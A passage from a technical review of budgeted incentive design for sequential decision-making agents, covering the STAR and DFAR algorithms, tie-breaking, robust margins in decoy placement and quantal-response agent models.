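Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR, but not STAR, on randomly generated problems. In each problem, the agent started from an initial state and passed through five layers of 10 states each. It had 10 actions in every state, each leading to a different state in the next layer. All rewards were drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. They compared DFAR's payoff with the optimum, found by brute force, and averaged the results over 10,000 problems. The runs took about 15 hours in total on a desktop computer.

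With no budget, the designer's average payoff was 2.5, as expected, because the agent ignores her rewards when it chooses its five moves, and each move brings her 0.5 on average. With a budget of 1, DFAR's payoff lay between the theoretical guarantee and the optimum for every grid step they tried, but it didn't fall smoothly as the grid became coarser. They attribute this to the highest multiple of the grid step ε that fits below 1. With a step of 0.4, that multiple is 0.8, so DFAR treats all rewards between 0.8 and 1 as the same.

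They also varied the budget from 0 to 2 for grid steps of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Finer grids gave higher payoffs, and the differences shrank as the budget grew. The guarantee is weak for a coarse grid. With five time steps and a grid step of 0.2, H · ε is 1, so a designer with a budget of 1 is guaranteed only the optimal payoff for a budget of 0, minus 1. This averages 1.5, which is less than she would get by offering nothing. In practice, DFAR did better than the guarantee.

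The simulations confirm that the algorithm works, but they are little guide to how it would do in an application. Ben-Porat and colleagues would have preferred real data, but used only synthetic rewards because those of a real agent and designer are hard to obtain. The two parties' rewards were independent, which probably made the designer's task easier, since the agent gives up little reward on many of the paths that suit her. Where the two parties' interests conflict, as they do at the three sites, the same budget would achieve less. The problems were also small enough to enumerate, with 10^5 paths each, so the tests don't measure DFAR's speed on problems too large for brute force.

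### When bonuses cost more in some places

When bonuses of the same size can use different amounts of budget, Ben-Porat and colleagues let C(x, s, a) be the budget needed to place a bonus of x on action a in state s. In STAR, the designer counts C(gap(s, a), s, a) against the budget instead of the gap, again rounding up. In DFAR, the agent's loss no longer determines how much budget a path needs, so they add the budget used so far to each pair as a third number and choose the best entry that uses at most B. The designer knows all the gaps in advance, so she could drop the agent's value and keep only the budget used and her own payoff.

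The proof for STAR does not carry over in general, although they write that it carries over unchanged. When a unit of bonus uses more budget on some moves than on others, the gap bonuses may not be the way to induce a policy that uses the least budget. In the four-path example, suppose each unit of bonus on the move right from s0 uses 3 units of budget, while a unit anywhere else uses 1. To bring the agent to s5, the gap formula places a bonus of 1 on each of the two moves right, which uses 3 + 1 = 4 units of budget. A single bonus of 2 on the move from s2 to s5 also makes the path optimal for the agent and uses only 2. With a budget of 2, both modified algorithms would miss the designer's best option.

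If every unit of bonus on an action has the same price, and that price never falls from one state to the next along the agent's route, postponing a bonus saves nothing and the gap formula remains the cheapest. Otherwise, the designer can take the policy the algorithm returns and solve the fixed-policy linear program with the prices in its objective. This may free some of her budget, but it won't recover a better policy that the algorithm has already rejected as too expensive.

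An expected-payment budget on a tree requires a similar change. When the designer splits her budget among the children, allocating y to child s_j uses only P(s_j | s, a) · y of the budget, because the agent collects those bonuses only if it reaches s_j.

### General graphs and later work

Neither algorithm covers a graph with both merging paths and chance moves. STAR would again pass several budgets to one state and fail to account for the savings from shared bonuses. DFAR fails because, with chance moves, the agent's expected loss no longer determines the total bonus a policy needs. The hitting-set argument above rules out a guarantee like STAR's for general graphs unless P = NP.

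STAR extends easily to several agents that share a budget, provided each moves on its own tree. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* assumes this kind of independence, in which no agent's action affects another's state, and gives each agent its own payments. The designer can join the trees under a common root and split the budget as before, adding the agents' payoffs without weighting them by probabilities.

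*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies a tree of players instead of a tree of states. Each player receives payments from her parent, the player above her, and pays her children, the players directly below her. The motivating example is a firm that pays contractors to collect data, who in turn pay the operators of data servers. In each round, a player sees which action her parent recommends and how much she will earn for taking it. She then chooses her own action and makes similar offers to her children.

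The smallest payment that works is again the gap between the best reward the child could get and the reward it gets from the recommended action. Suppose a child earns 5 from one action, which brings its parent nothing, and 3 from another, which brings the parent 4. The parent pays the child 2 to take the second action and keeps 2, and their combined reward rises from 5 to 7. Scheid and colleagues prove that when all players know the game and make such payments, the whole tree reaches the highest possible combined reward.

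The players in Scheid and colleagues' model can solve the problem from the bottom up, as in STAR, but without tracking a budget. Payments come out of the payer's own reward and have no cap, so paying one child doesn't reduce what is available for the others. With K actions per player and c children each, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of players times K^(c+1). Scheid and colleagues call an extension to Markov decision processes "a long step ahead", citing Ben-Porat and colleagues' hardness proof. But that proof depends on a budget cap, and without one the problem is easy for a single agent whose rewards and actions the designer knows.

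*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) also works backwards from the last step of a sequential problem to the first, and solves linear programs to find the contracts. It minimises the designer's total payment and sets no fixed budget, so here too, spending more at one step doesn't reduce what can be spent at another.

For budgeted contracts with several agents, such guarantees depend heavily on the details of the problem. In these models, the designer offers each agent a share of the reward from a joint project, and there is no sequence of states. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) shows that when agents can only work or shirk, the known approximation guarantees for the designer's payoff still hold under a budget, up to constant factors. *One Action Too Many* (2025) shows that the budgeted problem becomes hard to approximate if each agent can combine several actions, although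 without a budget an efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best profit for a broad class of projects. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* proves that when a single budget covers agents who act one after another, finding the best adaptive plan is NP-hard even for two agents with two actions each.

### Ties in the guarantees

Ben-Porat and colleagues overstate the main theorems for STAR and DFAR by claiming that the designer gets the promised payoff under any policy that is optimal for the agent once the bonuses are in place. Both algorithms offer bonuses that exactly close the gap with the agent's default policy, so that policy remains optimal too. In the four-path example with a budget of 1, the agent can still go to s4 after the designer offers a bonus of 1 for moving to s3. The designer then gets 2 instead of the promised 3.5.

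A lemma in their appendix states a weaker result for STAR, that some optimal policy of the agent gives the designer the promised payoff. This result is correct, and payments that exactly equal the gap cannot guarantee more. Both guarantees therefore depend on the assumption that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers.

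## Protecting the design against ties and misread bonuses

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much can depend on the way an agent breaks ties. The agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid to one of two goals, worth 3 and 2 to it, and stays at the one it reaches. The designer can place a bonus in only one cell, on the way to the goal worth 2, and she earns 1 if the agent enters that cell. Her budget is 1, and there is no discounting.

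If the bonus is x, the agent gets 3 by going to the first goal and 2 + x by going through the bonus cell to the second. For any x below 1 it goes to the first goal, and the designer gets nothing. At x = 1 the two routes are equally good for the agent, so the designer gets either 1 or 0, depending on which one it happens to take. A bonus scheme b therefore has two payoffs:

```
optimistic payoff = max V(π, g) over all policies π that are optimal for the agent under b
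worst-case payoff = min V(π, g) over the same policies
```

With a bonus of 1, the optimistic payoff is 1 and the worst-case payoff is 0. Every smaller bonus also has a worst-case payoff of 0, so the designer can't guarantee herself more than 0. The integer program described earlier maximises the optimistic payoff, so it would return 1.

The worst case can occur even if the agent isn't hostile. An agent that changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so would also go to the first goal.

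### Paying slightly more than the gap

The usual remedy is to offer a slightly larger bonus than necessary. With a budget of 1.01, the designer could offer a bonus of 1.01, and the agent would strictly prefer the route through the bonus cell. Wu and colleagues call this a folklore solution and trace it to a 2004 report on Stackelberg games by von Stengel and Zamir.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the remedy works in any process without cycles if the designer can reward actions and has a little extra budget. They start from a scheme under which the target policy ties with others, and add a further bonus to the target action in every state s:

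```
extra(s) = δ · 2^d(s)
```

Here δ is a small positive number, and d(s) must be the largest number of moves the agent can still make from s for the proof to work. If the agent departs from the target policy in s, it gives up δ · 2^d(s) and can collect at most δ · (2^(d(s)−1) + … + 2 + 1) = δ · (2^d(s) − 1) in extra bonuses afterwards. It therefore loses at least δ overall, so a policy that used to tie with the target policy is now worse.

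The paper defines d(s) as the depth of s, which elsewhere in the paper means the distance from the root. With that meaning, the weights increase with distance from the root, and the remedy can backfire. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the agent can either stop at the start or go on to a second state, where it chooses between two final moves. The designer wants it to stop at once, but her target policy must also specify a move in the second state. If d(s) is the distance from the root, the agent gets δ for stopping and 2δ for going on and making the specified move, so it goes on. If d(s) is the number of moves left, it gets 4δ for stopping and 2δ for going on and making that move, so it stops.

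The extra bonuses total the sum of δ · 2^d(s) over all states. The designer can make this total as small as she likes by choosing a small enough δ, but some of the bonuses then become tiny. In a chain of 30 moves with an extra budget of 0.01, the bonus on the last move is about 10^−11, which would sway an agent that calculates exactly but almost no other agent.

She can often avoid the doubling. The same small bonus on the target action in every state is enough if every route has the same number of moves, or if the process continues forever with discounting. The target policy collects the bonus at every step, and a policy that departs from the target misses it at least once. If the target is a deterministic path, she needs the bonus only on the moves along that path.

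None of this helps a designer who has already spent her whole budget, as in the grid example with a budget of 1. Another difficulty is that when bonuses are placed on states, the agent's best response may never be unique. Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid so that two routes lead through the bonus cell to the second goal, and two others lead to the first goal. The bonus raises the value of both routes through its cell by the same amount, so they always tie. This tie is harmless because the designer earns 1 on either route, but a method that required a unique best response would reject every scheme here, however large the budget.

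A similar problem arises in security games, where a defender assigns patrols to targets and an attacker then chooses one to attack. Researchers commonly assumed that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, reasoning that the defender could ensure this by adjusting her patrols very slightly. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can be impossible if each patrol has to cover a fixed group of targets. To make one target slightly more attractive, the defender has to cover it less, which also changes the protection of other targets.

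In their example, the standard solution nominally gives the defender a payoff of −1/3. No small adjustment makes the attacker strictly prefer the intended target, and the best payoff the defender can get by adjusting the solution slightly is about −2/3. A quite different patrol plan guarantees her almost −1/2. To find such plans, Guo and colleagues discard every target that the defender cannot make the attacker's unique best choice, then solve the ordinary problem for the rest. This takes about as long as computing the standard solution.

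They also generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. Depending on the setting, the standard solution's predicted payoff was higher than the payoff it could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games, and another plan guaranteed a higher payoff in 4% to 14%. They warn that this overoptimism could lead a defender to buy too few patrols. The designer on the grid runs a similar risk if she sets her budget by the optimistic payoff, because she would conclude that a budget of exactly 1 is enough.

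### Regions and margins

Small errors in the designer's model can do as much damage as ties. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) points out that when a solution relies on favourable ties, a slight change in the attacker's parameters can leave the defenders much worse off. On the grid, an agent that perceives a bonus of 1 as 0.99 goes to the first goal, however it breaks ties. In network security, the defender can only estimate how valuable a decoy will look to an attacker, so such misreadings are likely.

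Wu and colleagues deal with both problems by looking at all the bonuses that support a given behaviour. Let x(s) be the bonus at site s, one of the K states where the designer can place bonuses. For an occupancy measure m, let n(s) be the expected number of visits to s, which is the sum of m(s, a) over all actions a. The agent's payoff is then:

```
Σ r(s, a) · m(s, a)  +  Σ x(s) · n(s)
```

The first sum runs over all states and actions, and the second over the bonus sites. The region of m is the set of all bonus vectors x for which no other occupancy measure gives the agent more reward. Each comparison with another occupancy measure is linear in x, so the region is convex and has flat sides. If x lies on a side between the regions of m and another behaviour, the agent is indifferent between the two behaviours. On the grid, the region for the route through the bonus cell is x ≥ 1.

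The margin of a bonus scheme x is the largest number c such that m remains optimal for the agent after any shift in the bonuses whose absolute changes, summed over all sites, total at most c. A scheme with a positive margin is called an interior-point allocation because it lies inside the region where m is optimal, not on its boundary. The scheme must stay within the budget, but the shifted bonuses can exceed it, since they only describe what the agent might perceive.

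Suppose the designer on the grid offers her whole budget of 1.5, which gives her a margin of 0.5. If the agent undervalues the bonus by 30%, it perceives 1.05 and still takes the route she wants, but at 40% it perceives 0.9 and goes to the first goal.

With several sites, the designer has to add up the misreadings. A margin of 0.5 is enough if the agent misreads one bonus by 0.4 or two bonuses by 0.2 each, but it may not be enough if the agent misreads two by 0.3 each. The margin also covers mistakes about the agent's own reward for visiting a bonus site, which have the same effect as a misread bonus. It doesn't generally cover mistakes about rewards elsewhere.

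### Why a margin removes harmful ties

A positive margin protects the designer from ties if her payoff depends only on how often the agent visits the bonus sites. Suppose m is optimal for the agent under x with a margin of c, and let m′ be any other behaviour, with n′(s) visits to site s. Now lower the bonus at one site s by c. The agent's payoff from m falls by c · n(s), and its payoff from m′ falls by c · n′(s). By the definition of the margin, m is still optimal after this change, so it must have been better than m′ by at least c · (n(s) − n′(s)) to begin with. Raising the bonus by c gives the same inequality with n(s) and n′(s) exchanged. Together they give:

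```
agent's loss from choosing m′ instead of m  ≥  c · |n(s) − n′(s)|   for every bonus site s
```

If m′ ties with m, the agent's loss is 0, so n′(s) must equal n(s) at every site. The agent may still have several best responses, such as the two routes through the bonus cell, but they all visit any given bonus site equally often and give the designer the same payoff.

The same argument applies to misread bonuses. If the total misreading is less than c, the perceived bonuses are still inside the region and have a positive margin, so the designer again gets the full payoff. Wu and colleagues also derive bounds for agents that choose imperfectly.

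The argument fails if the designer cares about anything other than visits to bonus sites. In another grid from the same paper, the agent has no goals of its own. The designer earns 1 if the agent enters a particular cell, but she can place a bonus of at most 1, and only in a different cell. Two equally good routes lead to the bonus, and only one of them passes through the cell that earns her 1. Any positive bonus makes both routes optimal. A bonus of 0.5 has a margin of 0.5, yet its optimistic payoff is 1 and its worst-case payoff is 0.

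For designers with other payoffs, Wu and colleagues use a stricter condition. The intended behaviour must remain optimal after small changes to the agent's reward for any state-action pair, including pairs where no bonus is allowed. The argument above then applies to each pair separately, so every best response has the same occupancy measure. No scheme in the last example meets this condition, because the designer cannot reward one route without rewarding the other. If she could put a small bonus on a move found only on her preferred route, the tie would disappear.

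### When a robust optimum exists

A scheme is optimal here if it achieves the highest optimistic payoff the budget allows. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal scheme with a positive margin exists if and only if some optimal scheme leaves part of the budget unspent. They also prove that one exists if some scheme guarantees the optimal payoff however the agent breaks ties. On the grid, an optimal scheme with a positive margin exists for every budget above 1 but not for a budget of exactly 1.

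Unspent budget is enough because the designer can use it to raise the bonus at every site in an optimal scheme by the same tiny amount. She earns 1 for each visit to a site, so each policy becomes more attractive to the agent in proportion to what it earns her. Among the policies that used to tie, those that are best for her are now strictly ahead. If these policies still differ in how often they visit a site, she can lower the bonus there very slightly, which favours the policies that visit it least, and repeat this for other sites if necessary. The policies that remain tied visit every site equally often, and the scheme has a positive margin.

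For the converse, suppose a scheme guarantees the designer the optimum however the agent breaks ties. She can then lower one of its bonuses slightly. Because the agent has only finitely many deterministic policies, a small enough change cannot make a policy optimal for the agent if it was strictly worse before. The agent's new best responses were therefore all best responses before, and each gives the designer the optimum. The new scheme is still optimal and uses less than the full budget.

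This second argument holds for any designer payoff. The first part of the theorem also extends to any payoff if the designer can reward every action, because she can use the unspent budget for the small extra bonuses described above. Wu and colleagues leave open when a robust optimum exists for a designer who has a general payoff and can place bonuses only on states.

In the cases the theorem covers, the most a designer can guarantee with a budget of B is the optimistic payoff for a budget just below B. In the four-path example with a budget of 2, she can guarantee 3.5, while the optimistic payoff is 5. At the three sites with a budget of 9, she can guarantee total gains of 75 instead of 83, because funding sites 2 and 3 takes the whole budget. The two payoffs differ only when the budget is exactly at a threshold where her payoff jumps. Adding even 0.01 to such a budget removes the problem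 of ties, but it gives very little protection against misread bonuses.

### Computing the largest margin

The designer first solves the ordinary integer program, which gives her the optimistic optimum v* along with a scheme and a behaviour. She can't always move the scheme towards the middle of that behaviour's region, because the region may have no interior.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two routes and a decoy on each. The agent can choose a route directly or make a random first move that sends it along either route with equal probability. The random move is optimal only if the routes are equally good for the agent, which requires the first bonus to exceed the second by exactly 1. Its region is therefore a line, and its margin is 0. Taking the first route directly is just as good for the designer, and it is optimal whenever the first bonus exceeds the second by 1 or more, so its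 region is an area.

A scheme on the line is quite safe, since the agent meets a decoy on either route and the designer gets her payoff both ways. The margin measures how stable the agent's behaviour is, so it can understate how stable the designer's payoff is.

To find the largest margin, the designer therefore has to choose the behaviour m and the bonuses x together:

```
maximise    c
subject to  Σ x(s) ≤ B and x(s) ≥ 0 for every site s
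            the designer's payoff from m is v*
            for every site s:
                m is a best response to x with x(s) raised by c
                m is a best response to x with x(s) lowered by c
```

These 2K shifts are enough, although the definition of the margin covers infinitely many. Each of the 2K changes a single bonus by c in one direction, and every shift of total size c or less is a weighted average of them. The region is convex, so if it contains the 2K extreme points, it also contains every weighted average of them.

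She can express each best-response condition with the constraints used earlier for the ordinary program. Each of the 2K conditions needs its own set of agent values ν and slacks, but they all share the same occupancy measure, so one set of binary variables is enough. With three sites on a 10 × 10 grid, the program has six sets of agent values but only 400 binary variables. The constant N must be somewhat larger than before, because raising a bonus by c can increase the slacks.

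If the solution has c = 0, every optimal scheme uses the whole budget and no robust optimum exists. On the 4 × 4 grid with a budget of 1.5, the program maximises c subject to x ≤ 1.5 and x − c ≥ 1, which gives x = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues maximised the margin c by binary search. They chose a trial value, used the solver to check whether any optimal scheme had that margin, and halved the range of possible values after each check. They started with a range from 0 to the budget of 4, and usually needed 10 to 20 steps. A step took between 0.2 and 354 seconds on a 6 × 6 grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds on a 10 × 10 grid. Steps were slowest when the trial margin was slightly too large, because the solver had to prove that no scheme could achieve it. Even 20 steps of 354 seconds would take only about two hours.

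### Testing a scheme

A designer can test any bonus scheme for harmful ties, including one from a gradient method or from STAR or DFAR. She computes the agent's best achievable payoff with the bonuses and then solves:

```
minimise    the designer's payoff from m
subject to  m is a valid occupancy measure
            m gives the agent within ε of its best achievable payoff
```

With the bonuses fixed, this is a linear program, which is easy to solve. Setting ε to 0 would give the worst-case payoff directly, but rounding errors in the solver could then make the problem appear to have no solution. Wu and colleagues instead solve it for smaller and smaller values of ε. They prove that, for an optimal scheme, the results approach v* if and only if the scheme is safe against ties.

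On the 4 × 4 grid, a bonus of 1 gives a result of 0 for every ε. With a bonus of 1.5, the agent loses 0.5 whenever it takes the wrong route, so it can take that route with a probability of at most 2ε. The result is then 1 − 2ε, which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

They compared the largest-margin scheme with the one the ordinary integer program returned. In all three test environments, the attacker gets a reward of 1 for reaching a real target, the defender gets 1 when the attacker ends up at a decoy, and the budget is 4. Two are grids, where the attacker moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The third is an attack graph, a network of numbered states in which each action makes some next states more likely than others. It has one real target and two possible decoys.

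| | Attack graph | 6 × 6 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic optimum | 0.655 | 0.433 | 0.495 |
| Worst case, ordinary scheme | 0.248 | 0.398 | 0.494 |
| Worst case, largest-margin scheme | 0.655 | 0.433 | 0.495 |
| Budget used by ordinary scheme | 1.218 | 3.720 | 2.895 |
| Largest margin | 1.333 | 0.087 | 0.061 |

The worst-case figures are for the smallest values of ε in the published results. On the attack graph, the defender could lose more than 60% of her promised payoff to an unfavourable tie, even though the ordinary scheme left more than two thirds of her budget unspent. It placed 1.218 at the first decoy and nothing at the second, while the robust scheme placed 2.667 and 1.333. Once the ordinary program reaches the optimistic optimum, spending more does not improve its objective, so it can return a scheme on the edge of a region when a much safer one is available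 within the same budget.

On the 6 × 6 grid, a tie could reduce the defender's payoff by about 8%. The loss persisted with ε = 10^−10, so it doesn't come from the attacker's small allowance. On the 10 × 10 grid, the ordinary scheme did almost as well as the robust one, and Wu and colleagues say it may have had a positive margin too. An ordinary solver can return any optimal scheme, so its result may be safe by luck. The test takes little enough computation to run every time.

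The protection against misreading varies much more. On the attack graph, the robust scheme is safe if the attacker undervalues both decoys by up to a third. On the 6 × 6 grid, the scheme uses almost the whole budget and has a margin of 0.087, so the guarantee covers undervaluing both decoys by 2% but not by 3%. On the 10 × 10 grid, the limit is about 1.5%.

The figures for the 6 × 6 grid are slightly inconsistent. With a margin of 0.087 and two decoys, the inequality above implies that an attacker that gives up at most 0.001 can reduce the defender's payoff by at most 2 · 0.001/0.087, or about 0.023. In the published test with ε = 0.001, her worst-case payoff under the robust scheme was 0.379, or 0.054 below the optimum of 0.433. For ε = 0.0001 it was 0.425, a drop of 0.008, which would require a margin below 0.03. The scheme still appears safe against ties, since the results approach the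 optimum as ε shrinks, but it may tolerate less misreading than the reported margin suggests.

### Giving up payoff for a larger margin

The margin program considers only schemes that achieve the optimistic optimum. If they all have a small margin, the designer might do better with a scheme that promises slightly less and tolerates larger errors. The three-site example shows what she can gain. Her budget is 9, and she may have underestimated what it costs the agent to comply. If she divides any money left over equally among the sites she funds, she has these options:

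| Sites to fund | Sum of gains | Estimated cost | Left over | Tolerated error per funded site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 83 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 75 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 68 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The agent is sure to comply as long as the error at each funded site is smaller than the amount in the last column. This holds even if errors occur at all the funded sites at once, because the agent decides at each site separately. The margin is more cautious here. It is also 0.5 for sites 1 and 3, but it limits the sum of the errors, because the whole shift could fall on one site.

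Suppose the designer thinks the true costs could be up to 10% higher than her estimates. Sites 2 and 3 could then cost 9.9, which is more than she has, but sites 1 and 3 would cost at most 8.8. She can offer 3.3 at site 1 and 5.5 at site 3 and still have 0.2 left to break the ties. If the costs could be up to 20% higher, sites 1 and 3 could cost 9.6, and she would have to choose sites 1 and 2, which would cost at most 8.4.

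By choosing the safer scheme, she gives up a little gain to avoid the risk of losing much more. Suppose each true cost is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below her estimate. If she offers exactly 4 and 5 at sites 2 and 3, the agent complies at each with probability 1/2, and her total gain averages 41.5. If she funds sites 1 and 3 with 0.5 to spare at each, her total gain is always 75. She would need a budget of 10 to fund sites 2 and 3 with the same tolerance.

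The designer can divide the leftover money unequally. If she knows the cost at site 1 well but has only a rough idea of the cost at site 3, she can put nearly all the leftover money at site 3 and tolerate an error of almost 1 there.

To find such schemes in general, she can fix the margin c she needs and maximise her payoff subject to the same 2K best-response conditions as in the margin program, without requiring the payoff to be v*. This is again a mixed-integer linear program, and solving it for several values of c shows how much payoff she gives up for each level of safety. At separate sites like these three, she can add the tolerance she wants to each cost and solve the knapsack problem. With a tolerance of 0.6, the costs become 3.6, 4.6 and 5.6, and the best pair that fits within 9 is sites 1 and 2.

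## Agents that choose imperfectly

A margin protects the designer against an agent that misreads the bonuses but still picks what looks best to it. An agent can also read every bonus correctly and choose badly, because it is careless, runs out of time or plans with an approximate method. Researchers model such agents in ways that allow very different mistakes. Under quantal response, the agent can take any action, but mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss in reward grows. Under a worst-case model, it can follow any near-optimal policy, including the one that hurts the designer most. A biased agent makes the same mistake every time, for instance by giving too little weight to later rewards.

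### Quantal response

Wu and colleagues model a noisy agent by giving it a reward for acting randomly. Under a bonus scheme b, the agent chooses the occupancy measure m that maximises:

```
Σ (r(s, a) + b(s, a)) · m(s, a)  −  τ · Σ m(s, a) · log π(a | s)
```

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, which equals m(s, a) divided by the sum of m over all actions in s. The second term, including its minus sign, is τ times the entropy of the agent's choices. Entropy is zero if the agent never randomises and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The noise level τ sets how strongly the agent favours randomness. At τ = 0 the agent is fully rational, and as τ grows, rewards influence its choices less.

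When the agent makes a final choice between two actions, the formula gives the same logistic rule that Chen and colleagues use, with k = 1/τ. If one action is better by x, the agent takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x/τ)). In earlier states, the Q-values the agent compares also include the entropy it expects to collect later.

### A guarantee for small amounts of noise

Suppose the designer offers an optimal scheme with a positive margin. Let v* be her payoff from a rational agent, and let L be the agent's loss from its next-best policy, meaning the best deterministic policy that isn't optimal for it. Wu and colleagues prove that her payoff from a noisy agent is at least:

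```
( 1 − 2 · τ · log|A| / (L · (1 − γ)) ) · v*
```

|A| is the number of actions and the logarithm is natural. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and L = 0.1, a noise level of 0.0001 leaves the designer at least 97% of v*. Above about τ = 0.0036 the expression is negative, so the guarantee is empty.

The proof first bounds the reward the agent gives up for randomness. The entropy of one choice is at most log|A|, so the discounted total is at most log|A| / (1 − γ), and the agent gives up at most a constant multiple of τ times this amount. Any behaviour is a mixture of deterministic policies, and each suboptimal policy earns the agent at least L less than an optimal one. The total weight of suboptimal policies in the mixture is therefore at most the agent's total loss divided by L. Every optimal policy gives the designer v*, because a positive margin ensures that ties do not lower her value, and every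 suboptimal policy gives her at least 0.

The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues add the entropies of the noisy and the rational behaviour, but only the difference matters, and it can't exceed the larger entropy because neither is negative. Without the factor, the guarantee in the example rises to 98.6% and lasts until τ is about 0.0072.

Even the improved bound is very conservative, because L can be tiny for harmless reasons. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching some state and could make a slightly wrong move there. A policy with only that mistake earns the agent almost as much reward as an optimal one, so L is almost zero and the guarantee disappears. The designer also loses almost nothing from this mistake, but the proof assumes that every suboptimal policy is worthless to her.

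Wu and colleagues state a similar result for a second model, in which the agent prefers to spread its visits over all state-action pairs. Their formula replaces log|A| with the absolute value of log(|S| · |A| · (1 − γ)), which can't be right in general. With five states, two actions and γ = 0.9, that logarithm is zero, so the formula would imply that the designer keeps her full payoff however noisy the agent is. The same proof method gives a valid bound with log(|S| · |A|), again without the factor of 2.

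### Noise in the experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their largest-margin schemes against noisy attackers in the attack graph and the two grids described earlier, and compared them with schemes from the ordinary integer program. For reference, the optimistic optima in the three environments are 0.655, 0.433 and 0.495.

| Noise level τ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph, robust scheme | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
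| Attack graph, ordinary scheme | 0.407 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.500 |
| 6 × 6 grid, robust scheme | 0.0013 | 0.429 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 6 × 6 grid, ordinary scheme | 0.0009 | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.414 |
| 10 × 10 grid, robust scheme | 0.0012 | 0.489 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 10 × 10 grid, ordinary scheme | 0.0002 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

On the attack graph at τ = 0.001, the defender gets the full 0.655 with the robust scheme but only 0.446 with the ordinary one. Noise this small rarely leads the attacker into a serious mistake, so the loss comes from the tie in the ordinary scheme. The attacker is almost indifferent between the tied policies, so it randomises between them instead of choosing the one the defender prefers. The defender's payoff therefore lies between the optimistic value of 0.655 and the worst case of 0.248.

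At τ = 0.1 both schemes fail on both grids. The attacker reaches decoys far less often than one would expect from random wandering, probably because the model itself makes random movement valuable. With four actions, such movement is worth up to 0.1 · log 4, or about 0.14, per step. If γ is 0.9, an attacker that wanders forever collects up to 1.39, more than the reward of 1 for a real target. Reaching any target or decoy ends the process, so the modelled attacker has a reason to avoid them all. A careless human attacker would have no such reason, so the failure may be weak evidence about real defences.

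Wu and colleagues also computed the most a defender could earn if she knew the noise level and designed for it. They describe the robust scheme as close to this optimum, and in most of their tests it is. The exception is the 10 × 10 grid at τ = 0.1, where the optimum is 0.194, about 160 times what the robust scheme earned.

### Paying for reliability at the three sites

In the three-site example, the costs are 3, 4 and 5, the gains are 30, 38 and 45, and the budget is 9. If the agent follows the logistic rule with τ = 0.2, funding sites 2 and 3 with nothing to spare again yields an average sum of only 41.5. Funding sites 1 and 3 with 0.5 to spare at each makes the agent comply with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92.4%, and raises the average sum to 69.3. Funding sites 1 and 2 with 1 to spare at each raises compliance to 99.3%, but the average sum falls to 67.5.

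The best choice depends on the noise level:

| Noise level τ | Sites 2 and 3, nothing to spare | Sites 1 and 3, 0.5 to spare at each | Sites 1 and 2, 1 to spare at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41.5 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| 0.2 | 41.5 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 41.6 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 |

Above a noise level of about 0.24, the designer does better with the pair of sites that needs the smaller total bonus, because she has more of the budget left to make the agent comply reliably. The totals include the rare times the agent complies by mistake at a site with no bonus.

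She can also choose the reliability she wants and then calculate the bonus it requires. For the agent to comply with probability p, the bonus must exceed the agent's cost by τ · log(p / (1 − p)). At τ = 0.2, this margin is 0.59 for 95% compliance and 0.92 for 99%. Two sites at 99% need 1.84 beyond the agent's costs, so sites 1 and 2 are the only pair that fits within the budget of 9. Reliability matters even more on long paths, because an agent that makes each of 30 moves correctly with probability 0.99 completes the whole path only 74% of the time.

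### Any near-optimal response

A designer who doesn't know how her agent makes mistakes can plan for the worst case. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume only that the agent's choice gives it a payoff less than δ below its best. The designer maximises the payoff she would get if the agent made whichever of these choices is worst for her. The model covers an agent that misjudges its payoffs, doesn't quite understand the designer's commitment, can't find its best response, or has any mixture of these problems.

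Gan and colleagues study single-round games in which the designer has no budget. She commits to a probability for each of her m actions, and the agent then picks one of its n responses, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent may pick any response that is less than δ worse for it than its best one. Gan and colleagues exclude responses that are exactly δ worse because allowing them could leave the designer without a best strategy. In one of their examples, she has to use a certain action with a tiny probability ξ to make a harmful response more than δ worse for the agent than its best one, which earns her 1 − ξ. At ξ = 0 the harmful response is exactly δ worse, and if the agent could still choose it, her payoff would drop to 0. She would then want ξ to be as small as possible without being zero, so no best strategy would exist. They prove that when these responses are excluded, the designer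 always has a best strategy.

Their main result uses what they call the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest number such that, for every response, the designer has some strategy that makes this response better for the agent than all others by at least Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, she can guarantee herself at least her optimistic payoff minus δ/Δ. In the proof, she plays the optimistic strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ and otherwise plays the strategy that makes the intended response better by at least Δ. Under this mixture, the intended response is better by at least δ, so the agent has to choose it. With δ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.2, she loses at most 0.1 relative to her optimistic payoff.

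A fixed budget can take this protection away. At the three sites with a budget of 9, the designer can make the agent indifferent about complying at sites 2 and 3, but she can't make it strictly prefer to comply at both. Since the agent lands on each site a third of the time, refusing where it would have gained 0.5 costs it 0.5/3, or 1/6, in expectation. If the agent follows a deterministic policy, she can guarantee the following sums:

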